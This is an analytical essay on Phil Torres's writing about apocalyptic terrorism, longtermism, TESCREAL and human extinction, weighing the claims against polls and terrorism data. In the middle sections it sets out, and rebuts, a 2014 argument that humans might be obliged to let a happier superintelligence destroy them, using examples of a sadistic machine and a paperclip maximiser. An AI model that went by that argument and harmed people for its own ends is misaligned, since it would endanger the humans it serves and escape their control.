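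Torres did not always distinguish people who expect the apocalypse from people who try to bring it about. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, an article for *Skeptic* magazine, Torres (2016) conceded that most end-times believers pose no immediate danger, but also listed the dispensationalist "Armageddon lobby" as an active group alongside Aum and the Islamic State. A lobby can push a government towards war, which is serious, but its members are not releasing nerve gas, as Aum did. The October announcement went further. It moved from a projection that there would be billions of Christians and Muslims to "literally" billions who believe that Armageddon is around the corner, and then to fanatics with the means to start it.

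### How many people expect the end

Torres cited two polls to support the claim that apocalyptic belief is widespread. Pew Research Center's *Jesus Christ's Return to Earth* (2010) reported that 41 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050, with 23 per cent saying "definitely" and 18 per cent "probably", while 46 per cent did not expect it. A 2012 Pew survey found that 83 per cent of Muslims in Afghanistan and 72 per cent in Iraq expected the Mahdi in their lifetime. Torres cited only the countries with high figures. Pew asked the question in 23 countries, and in 14 of them fewer than half of Muslims expected this.

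Torres expected these percentages to rise, but the American one had not been rising. According to The Immanent Frame, 44 per cent had given the same answer in 1999. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only one in ten Americans expected Jesus to return in their lifetime. Pew asked a different question, so the drop from 41 per cent does not show a trend, but it does suggest that the size of the apocalyptic public depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

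### The forecast, link by link

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Torres argued that apocalyptic terrorism could become one of the greatest threats to civilisation by the end of the century. The argument in the August 2016 journal paper runs from environmental stress, through religious population growth and disruptive technology, to particular dates.

Torres called climate change and species loss "context risks" because they affect the likelihood of nearly every other danger. To explain how they could encourage apocalyptic belief, Torres relied on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who argued that people are more likely to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens their identity and dignity, when losing is unthinkable, or when no ordinary human means can solve it. Environmental collapse could create all three conditions, and floods and famines would also seem to confirm the prophecies that mention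 them.

Syria is the paper's only worked example. Torres cited a 2015 study as drawing a "straight line of causation" from climate change to the drought of 2007–2010 and from the drought to the civil war, in which the Islamic State grew strong. Other researchers have disputed the study. Even if each of the three steps independently had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only about one in three. Torres's *Skeptic* article dates the apocalyptic turn in the Islamic world to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which suggests another origin for the Islamic State.

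Torres cited a 2015 Pew projection that more than 60 per cent of humanity would be Christian or Muslim by 2050, with 2.9 billion Christians and 2.8 billion Muslims, and took it to mean that the world as a whole was becoming more religious. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), however, reports that the combined share stayed at 54.4 per cent during the decade in which Torres was writing. The Christian share of the world's population fell by 1.8 points to 28.8 per cent, and the Muslim share rose by 1.8 points to 25.6 per cent. The religiously unaffiliated are older and have fewer children, but their share rose from 23.3 to 24.2 per cent because so many people left the religion of their childhood. Pew now measures religion in China differently, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the old projection, and one flat decade cannot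 settle what will happen by 2050.

Torres's second argument does not depend on religion's share of the world population. If a fixed fraction of believers are extremists, the number of extremists grows with the number of believers. The number of believers is growing, with 122 million more Christians and 347 million more Muslims in ten years, but the effect is modest. The two religions had about 4.3 billion members in 2020, so reaching 5.7 billion by 2050 would mean a third more extremists. If each extremist had the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 3 per cent risk would become a 4 per cent risk. The forecast therefore depends on the fraction of believers who are extremists, on what extremists can do, or on both. Torres gave reasons for thinking that this fraction would rise, but the population figures are not evidence for it.

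The forecast treats technology both as a weapon and as a source of upheaval. Torres expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to change society fast enough to meet Juergensmeyer's conditions by themselves, and quoted his remark that "radical change breeds radical religion". The paper says that past technological revolutions inspired fanaticism but names none. Better support comes from the IEET's director, Hughes (2012), who observed in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that apocalyptic Christians had begun to write human enhancement into their end-times scenarios, and who thought violent confrontation increasingly likely.

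The dates come from the scholar David Cook. The Islamic calendar reaches the year 1500 in about 2076. When it last reached a new century, in 1979, the Iranian Revolution took place and some 500 insurgents seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, claiming to have the Mahdi with them. In Twelver Shia tradition, 2039 will be the 1,200th anniversary of the Mahdi's disappearance. Cook thought that violent movements might arise to purify the world for the Mahdi's return and, if they captured a state, start a regional war. For American militias, Torres added 19 April, the date on which the Waco siege ended in 1993 and Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

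A calendar like this helps the police anticipate when an existing movement might act, but it is little help in predicting how large or well armed the movement will be. The evidence for 2076 also comes from a single turn of the century, and the messianic unrest around the thousandth anniversary of the Mahdi's disappearance led to the Bahai faith, not a catastrophe.

### Rees's fifty-fifty

Torres twice cited an estimate by Martin Rees to support the sense of urgency. In September 2015 Torres described it as a 50 per cent chance of "surviving the current century", and in October as a 50 per cent probability of "annihilation", a figure Torres also gave as their own.

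In his book, Rees put the odds at no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" will last the century, as quoted in Tickell (2003), *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. He explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. About fifteen years after the book, in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he called the extinction of the species "most unlikely". His estimate is for a global catastrophic risk, from which humanity might recover, so it does not support even odds of extinction. The book's British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, makes it easy to misread the estimate that way, but Torres gave it correctly in a 2016 interview with INDY Week.

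### Terrorism since the forecast

Torres was writing when deaths from terrorism were at their peak. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 10,882 deaths in 2015, the highest figure since its data begin in 2007, and 5,582 in 2025, the lowest. The number of Christians and Muslims grew over that period, so either the fraction of extremists did not stay fixed or something else mattered much more. Since 2007 deaths have fallen by 99 per cent in Iraq and 95 per cent in Afghanistan, the two countries where Torres found the strongest expectation of the Mahdi. Part of the Afghan fall must reflect the Taliban's victory in 2021, but that too suggests that war, not prophecy, drives the number of deaths.

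Torres had cited the 2014 edition of the same index as evidence that religious extremism was the main cause of terrorism. The 2026 edition calls conflict the primary driver, and only 1 per cent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. The two statements are compatible, since a war can produce recruits who then fight for a religious cause. But recruits in sub-Saharan Africa tend to give non-religious reasons for joining. Abuse by state security forces was the tipping point for 71 per cent of them, and a quarter mentioned a total lack of jobs.

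The index is also evidence against Torres's claim in *Skeptic* that religious groups tend to treat violence as an end in itself. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that jihadists in sub-Saharan Africa have been attacking civilians less often in order to win support and consolidate territory, which implies that they want to govern afterwards.

None of this shows that the danger has passed. The institute warns that the improvement may be temporary, given the war with Iran, open conflict between Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the escape of more than 20,000 people from camps holding Islamic State fighters and their families. Annual death tolls are also a poor guide to the chance of the event Torres feared most, a rare attack that kills millions, because they record attacks on a far smaller scale. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people.

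### Objections to Torres's picture of religion

Reviewers were kinder to the book's science than to its account of faith. Call, in a review titled *The End*, praised the research and thought it would uphold the factual claims, "if not its opinions on religious activity". She expected the book to cause controversy among religious groups and possibly offend Muslims, but noted that it criticized only apocalyptic beliefs. That description would be too generous to the journal paper, in which Torres wrote that religion in general "normalizes bad epistemological habits", a claim that treats a Quaker and a member of Aum as versions of the same problem. A hostile reader on Goodreads complained that Torres seemed incapable of considering any other worldview.

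The astronomer Salman Hameed (2012) read the Mahdi survey more calmly. In *Pew Survey*, he pointed out that people throughout history have thought their own time was the important one and looked for signs of the end in it. If so, the high figures in Afghanistan may be close to normal for a devout society, and are not by themselves evidence of a coming wave of violence.

A deeper difficulty is that secular movements can be apocalyptic too. Hughes traced millennial hopes from religion into the Enlightenment, revolutionary socialism and transhumanism. Torres partly agreed. In the Religion Dispatches interview *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes*, they found millenarian elements in Marxism and Nazism and said Ray Kurzweil's vision of a technological Singularity was close to some Christian ideas, a comparison Torres later pressed much harder. Torres's own remedies were somewhat millenarian too. They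 doubted that education would be enough, and told Gilliland and Ivanova that the best hopes were space colonies, a superintelligence to guide us, and redesigned human minds less prone to delusion.

Torres told Religion Dispatches that secular thinking about the end of the world is fundamentally different from older religious thinking because it rests on evidence, although some of its scenarios are speculative. That is a fair point about what people should believe, but it does not help predict who will be violent, because a person can be as ready to kill for a well-supported fear as for a revelation. The warning sign is the belief that history is about to reach a violent, redeeming end in which one has a personal part to play. Some religious people and some atheists believe this, though most religious people do not.

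### The best case for the forecast

Torres's forecast is still a reasonable worry without the demographic argument. The four deadliest terrorist organisations of 2025, which together caused 70 per cent of terrorism deaths, are all jihadist, and the Islamic State, the most openly apocalyptic of them, is still the deadliest. Some analysts had taken the Mahdi survey as seriously as Torres did. *Mahdism (and Sectarianism and Superstition) Rises in the Islamic World*, an article for the History News Network, called the survey's findings disturbing and important for American foreign and defence policy. The forecast also runs to the end of the century, so a decade of falling deaths is a short test of it.

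The best evidence is Aum, a small group that wanted to start the final war and made a chemical weapon with 1990s technology. Such a group could matter more in future even if apocalyptic belief never spreads. Rees told Vision that only a tiny fraction of people have ever wanted mass destruction, but the damage any one of them could do used to be limited. Lone attackers in the West have so far used trucks and guns. They carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks there over five years, by the institute's count, and are three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more.

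## From using Parfit's argument to rejecting longtermism

In their early work, Torres relied on an argument from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

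The loss of everyone who would have lived later explains this, not the number of dead. In a world of eight billion people, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills only 80 million more. But Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could live in the future if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a stable population and hundred-year lives.

One can accept Parfit's argument without thinking that more happy people always make the world better. The important loss might be that of science and art, or of projects that each generation hands on to the next. But Torres's first use of the argument, in December 2014, was based on the loss of happiness.

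### A machine happier than humanity

The essay, "When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right", concludes that we may have a duty to build a superintelligence and may also have a duty to let it destroy us. Torres reasons roughly as follows.

1. Future people matter as much as present people, so extinction is bad because it prevents their happiness and deprives the universe of meaning.
2. A superintelligence might be capable of happiness as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a guinea pig's.
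3. Not building it would prevent that happiness. We therefore have the same reason to build it as we have to prevent our own extinction.
4. The right action is the one that produces the most happiness for sentient life on Earth.
5. A single superintelligence could be happier than all human beings put together, much as one person might be happier than all the world's ants.
6. If such a machine's happiness required our destruction, we might therefore be obliged to allow it.

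Torres gives two examples. One is a machine that enjoys torturing and killing people. Unplugging it would destroy more happiness than it saved, so a utilitarian should leave it running. The other machine only wants to make paperclips, which gives its life meaning, and it needs our atoms to make them. Torres compares it to people who build a house without asking the worms and squirrels on the site.

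The duty to build the machine comes from the first three steps, and anyone who accepts Parfit's comparison because of art or science can reject that duty. The duty to let the machine kill us comes from the fourth and fifth steps and does not depend on Parfit, because by then the machine exists and its happiness counts like anyone else's.

Parfit's argument actually makes the second conclusion harder to reach. Let A be the machine's happiness over its whole existence, H the happiness of everyone now alive, and F the happiness of all later human generations. The comparison with the world's ants supports A > H. But killing humanity also costs F, so the conclusion needs

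A > H + F

and Parfit's whole point is that F may be vastly larger than H. At the end of the essay Torres does suppose that the machine's happiness could exceed anything humanity could generate, which would be enough, but the ants give no reason to believe it. The sadist example also leaves out an option. A utilitarian who could restrain the machine without unplugging it would lose only the pleasure it takes in killing, not all its happiness.

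Torres drew out these conclusions without endorsing them. Torres called the utilitarian premise open to debate and began the summary with "if one accepts Parfit's argument", but stated the claim about the value of future people as fact. Torres was already uneasy about filling the future with digital minds. They suggested in the essay that a humanity unable to spread through space could simulate its descendants on a computer, but in a footnote they were tempted by the view that nobody should create a world with so much suffering.

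### From defender to critic

For the next few years Torres largely agreed with the people they would later attack. Torres's 2017 textbook, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, was an introduction to existential risk. In October of that year, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) responded to an argument by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, that AI was not an existential threat.

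Shermer thought that a machine without emotions would not want anything, including to harm us. Torres had already argued in 2016 that a machine could destroy us without hating us, and now added that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feeling anything. Goals even slightly different from ours could be enough. Shermer also expected progress to be gradual enough for people to see the danger coming. Torres answered that AI systems, unlike cars, can design better versions of themselves, and each improvement could speed up the next. Torres agreed with Bostrom that the "default outcome" would be "doom", but allowed that the risk might turn out to be over-hyped. "Facing Disaster" (2018) again listed superintelligence among the greatest dangers of the century, along with environmental damage and the spread of destructive technology.

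Torres changed their mind soon afterwards. In 2019 a colleague told them that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was "the devil". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls disagreeing strongly but being "basically on board" a few months later. By 2021, in Aeon's *Against longtermism*, they described themselves as a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea. They now thought longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

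### Whether the future outweighs the present

Torres's other essay of 2021, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), gives the reasons at length. The main one is arithmetical. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and consider an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

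10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶

or a million lives. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny change to the odds. On their figures they would have to toss a coin.

Torres thinks this is why rich admirers of longtermism worry so little about global warming. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for superintelligence. Warming could kill many people and still rank low among dangers judged by their effect on the next billion years. Torres also quotes a dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more.

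Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote a long reply to the 2021 essays. Balwit's best point is about how Torres quotes Bostrom. Torres quotes him as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities "one, two, three, and four", but the sentence begins by limiting this to standard utilitarians, and Bostrom is not one. Torres also quotes his remark that the collapse of civilisation would be "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps view both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Beckstead's claim holds only if other things are equal, and they are not, because a donation saves more lives in a poor country.

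Balwit also argued that longtermists are deciding where the next dollar should go, not how the world should divide all its money. They were spending about $200 million a year, while philanthropists alone were giving at least $5 billion to work on climate change. On this view, someone can think the world should spend much more on the climate and still give their own money to preventing pandemics. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's reply with comments throughout and said that it got "almost everything wrong".

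Balwit is right about the quotations and right that low priority is not indifference. But the calculation with 10¹⁴ people does not depend on a misquotation, and it still equates a million present lives with a tiny change in the odds.

Torres's main disagreement with longtermism is about people who might never exist. In the same essay, Torres says we should care equally about people whenever they live, so if our carbon emissions will make somebody suffer in the year 3000, that suffering counts in full. But Torres rejects the claim that creating a happy person is as good as saving one. Without that claim, and with eight billion people alive, the same reduction in risk saves 80 lives in expectation, not a million. That is still worth doing if it is cheap, but saving a million people for certain is much better.

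### What believers might do

Torres also warned that longtermism could excuse atrocities. If a future of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated people depends on what we do now, almost any act to secure it could seem justified. Torres noted that Bostrom had kept pre-emptive violence and worldwide surveillance among the options for protecting humanity's potential. They also quoted the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who had worried about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's calculations seriously.

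Balwit replied that longtermists had raised this problem themselves. They had written about "fanaticism", the pursuit of tiny chances of enormous gains, and about why nobody should do harm for a good cause. Häggström supports longtermism and resented this use of his words. Torres had acknowledged that some longtermists want limits on what people may do for the far future.

It seems to me a mistake to count Häggström's support against Torres, since a worry is just as serious when a supporter of the view raises it. A rule against doing harm helps only if people keep to it when they think the whole future is at stake. Still, Torres showed only that someone could use the argument to justify mass killing, and gave no example of a longtermist who had.

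Torres had judged the beliefs of apocalyptic sects in the same way in 2016, by what their holders might do. In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres repeatedly compares longtermism to religion, calling it a secular religion and likening the hope of a friendly superintelligence to the Rapture. But they do not mention agential risk or connect the charge with their earlier typology.

The typology would not have picked out longtermists, because nobody wants human extinction less than they do. The February 2016 criterion, whether agents want their own group to survive the violence, works better, because a longtermist's group is mainly people who do not exist yet, and it could survive the deaths of most people alive today. But the method still cannot show how many believers would act on their beliefs. The donors Torres names, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are more likely to cause harm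 through neglect, by funding the wrong problem, than through violence.

### Whose potential

Torres's remaining objection is to longtermism's goal. Torres takes longtermists' talk of humanity's "potential" to mean conquering nature, maximising economic output, replacing humanity with a posthuman species and filling the universe with simulated people. Torres argues that few people have ever asked for this future, so few would regard its loss as a catastrophe.

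Balwit answered that longtermists agree far more about what to avoid than about what to build. Some want a peaceful humanity that stays on Earth for a billion years, and many have no interest in transhumanism. Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would take its time deciding what it wants. The passages Torres quotes from Bostrom and Ord object to permanently ruling out a posthuman future, but they don't insist that anyone choose one. Belfield conceded more in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, which replied to an earlier short book by Torres. Belfield thought that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's.

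That seems fair, except that keeping an option open is not quite neutral. If it would be a catastrophe for humanity to stay as it is for ever, the posthuman option must be worth a great deal, and someone who would happily see humanity stay as it is has no reason to accept that. This commitment is much weaker than the one Torres describes.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the criticism beyond longtermism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, and *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, spells it out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement, singularitarians expect a sudden technological transformation, and modern cosmists want to carry mind into space. The Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning,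 and many of them worry about AI.

Gebru and Torres used the term TESCREAL to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in every area. Their paper traces the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement (DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is a guide to the paper). In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) writes that the old eugenicists favoured certain groups within the human species, while people such as the investor Peter Thiel want to transform human beings into something fundamentally different.

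In 2023 Hughes, the IEET's director, and the researcher Eli Sennesh published one of the earliest replies, calling the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. They shared some of Torres's criticisms of these philosophies and of the Silicon Valley elite, but argued that each philosophy has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres had ignored. They wanted the left to have its own vision of the technological future, and feared that condemning all seven movements would discredit any serious thought about that future. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

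Brennan made a related objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Many effective altruists accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, but Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all.

The movements are linked through people such as Bostrom, who helped found the IEET and also inspired much of longtermism. People who read the same books and share the same donors can arrive at similar ideas without conspiring. But a shared history does not show that the members agree now, and Hughes, a transhumanist and social democrat, is a good counterexample.

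In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) now uses "TESCREAL" as a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and "TESCREAList" for anyone who accepts it. This answers Brennan, because an effective altruist who only buys mosquito nets no longer counts as a TESCREAList. It also means that belonging to one of the seven movements is no longer evidence of what a person believes.

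### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

By 2025 Torres had a replacement for Parfit's argument. In a paper for a bioethics journal, they asked whether it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. They divided the question into two parts, one about Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and the other about Being Extinct, the state afterwards when there are no more people. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it brings suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether Being Extinct is bad.

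| View | Being Extinct | If everyone freely stopped having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Neither good nor bad | Nothing bad would have happened |
| Further-loss | Bad, perhaps far worse than the dying | Still a very great loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing to exist | A good way for humanity to end |

Suppose a disaster kills more and more people over a week. On nearly all views, it gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, the badness stops rising on the equivalence view and rises sharply on the further-loss view, which is Parfit's. On the pro-extinctionist view, the badness falls because there will be no more human suffering.

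Torres describes themselves as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". On this view, if nobody is left to miss humanity, nobody is worse off for its absence. Torres still takes extinction seriously, since a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be the worst one possible. They add that dying out could involve a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

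Balwit's 2021 reply contains a good test of the view. Suppose everyone on Earth discovered that they were sterile. Many would grieve for the children they had wanted, and Torres can count that grief. Balwit thinks there would be a further loss, because nobody would be there to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres has to deny that further loss, which many people will find hard to accept. But accepting it also has a hard consequence. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though each person would only be declining to become a parent.

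The equivalence view answers only half of the 2014 argument. If the absence of happy beings is not bad, we have no duty to build a superintelligence for the sake of its happiness. But once the happy machine exists, a utilitarian can agree that killing everyone is terrible for humans and still say that the machine gains more than we lose. To reject that conclusion, Torres needs a different principle, that one being's pleasure cannot justify killing another. The 2025 paper does not address this problem, because its discussion of what would be lost in extinction sets aside machines that matter morally. Torres does object there that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of value, which suggests how Torres would answer.

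Torres's view of the danger had also changed. In 2017 they expected doom by default, but now they were "quite skeptical" of AI doomers, people who think that a superintelligence would probably kill us all. Discussing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how this might happen, Torres observed that extra details make a story more believable but less probable. That is a sound objection to a scenario, but it doesn't address the argument Torres had used against Shermer, which required only a powerful machine with the wrong goals. For their other reasons, Torres refers readers to earlier articles and other critics.

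### The warning of 2026

Torres is more alarmed in recent writing than the word "skeptical" suggests. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) warned in November that our species would probably die out if AI companies succeeded in building a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview. The companies say that a misaligned machine would kill everyone, but Torres fears that a machine that did what its makers wanted would help posthumans replace us. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) reports that they are now founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", eleven years after the founding of the X-Risks Institute.

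Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, distinguishes two kinds of human extinction. Terminal extinction means that our species disappears forever, and final extinction means that it does so without leaving any worthy successors. Someone who wants to upload their mind and live as a posthuman may dread final extinction but welcome terminal extinction. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction can therefore want opposite futures.

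This distinction is useful, but it is awkward for the equivalence view. On that view, it would be wrong for posthumans to replace us by force because of the killing involved. But nothing would be wrong if everyone freely chose to upload their minds or to have no more biological children, and nobody suffered or died early, even though our species would still be gone. Torres can reply that people will not be given a free choice, which is plausible when a few companies are making the decisions. To object to the replacement itself, Torres would have to say that something of value disappears with *Homo sapiens*. In a note to the 2025 paper, Torres expresses sympathy for a view of this sort, which they call humanism and class as a further-loss view.
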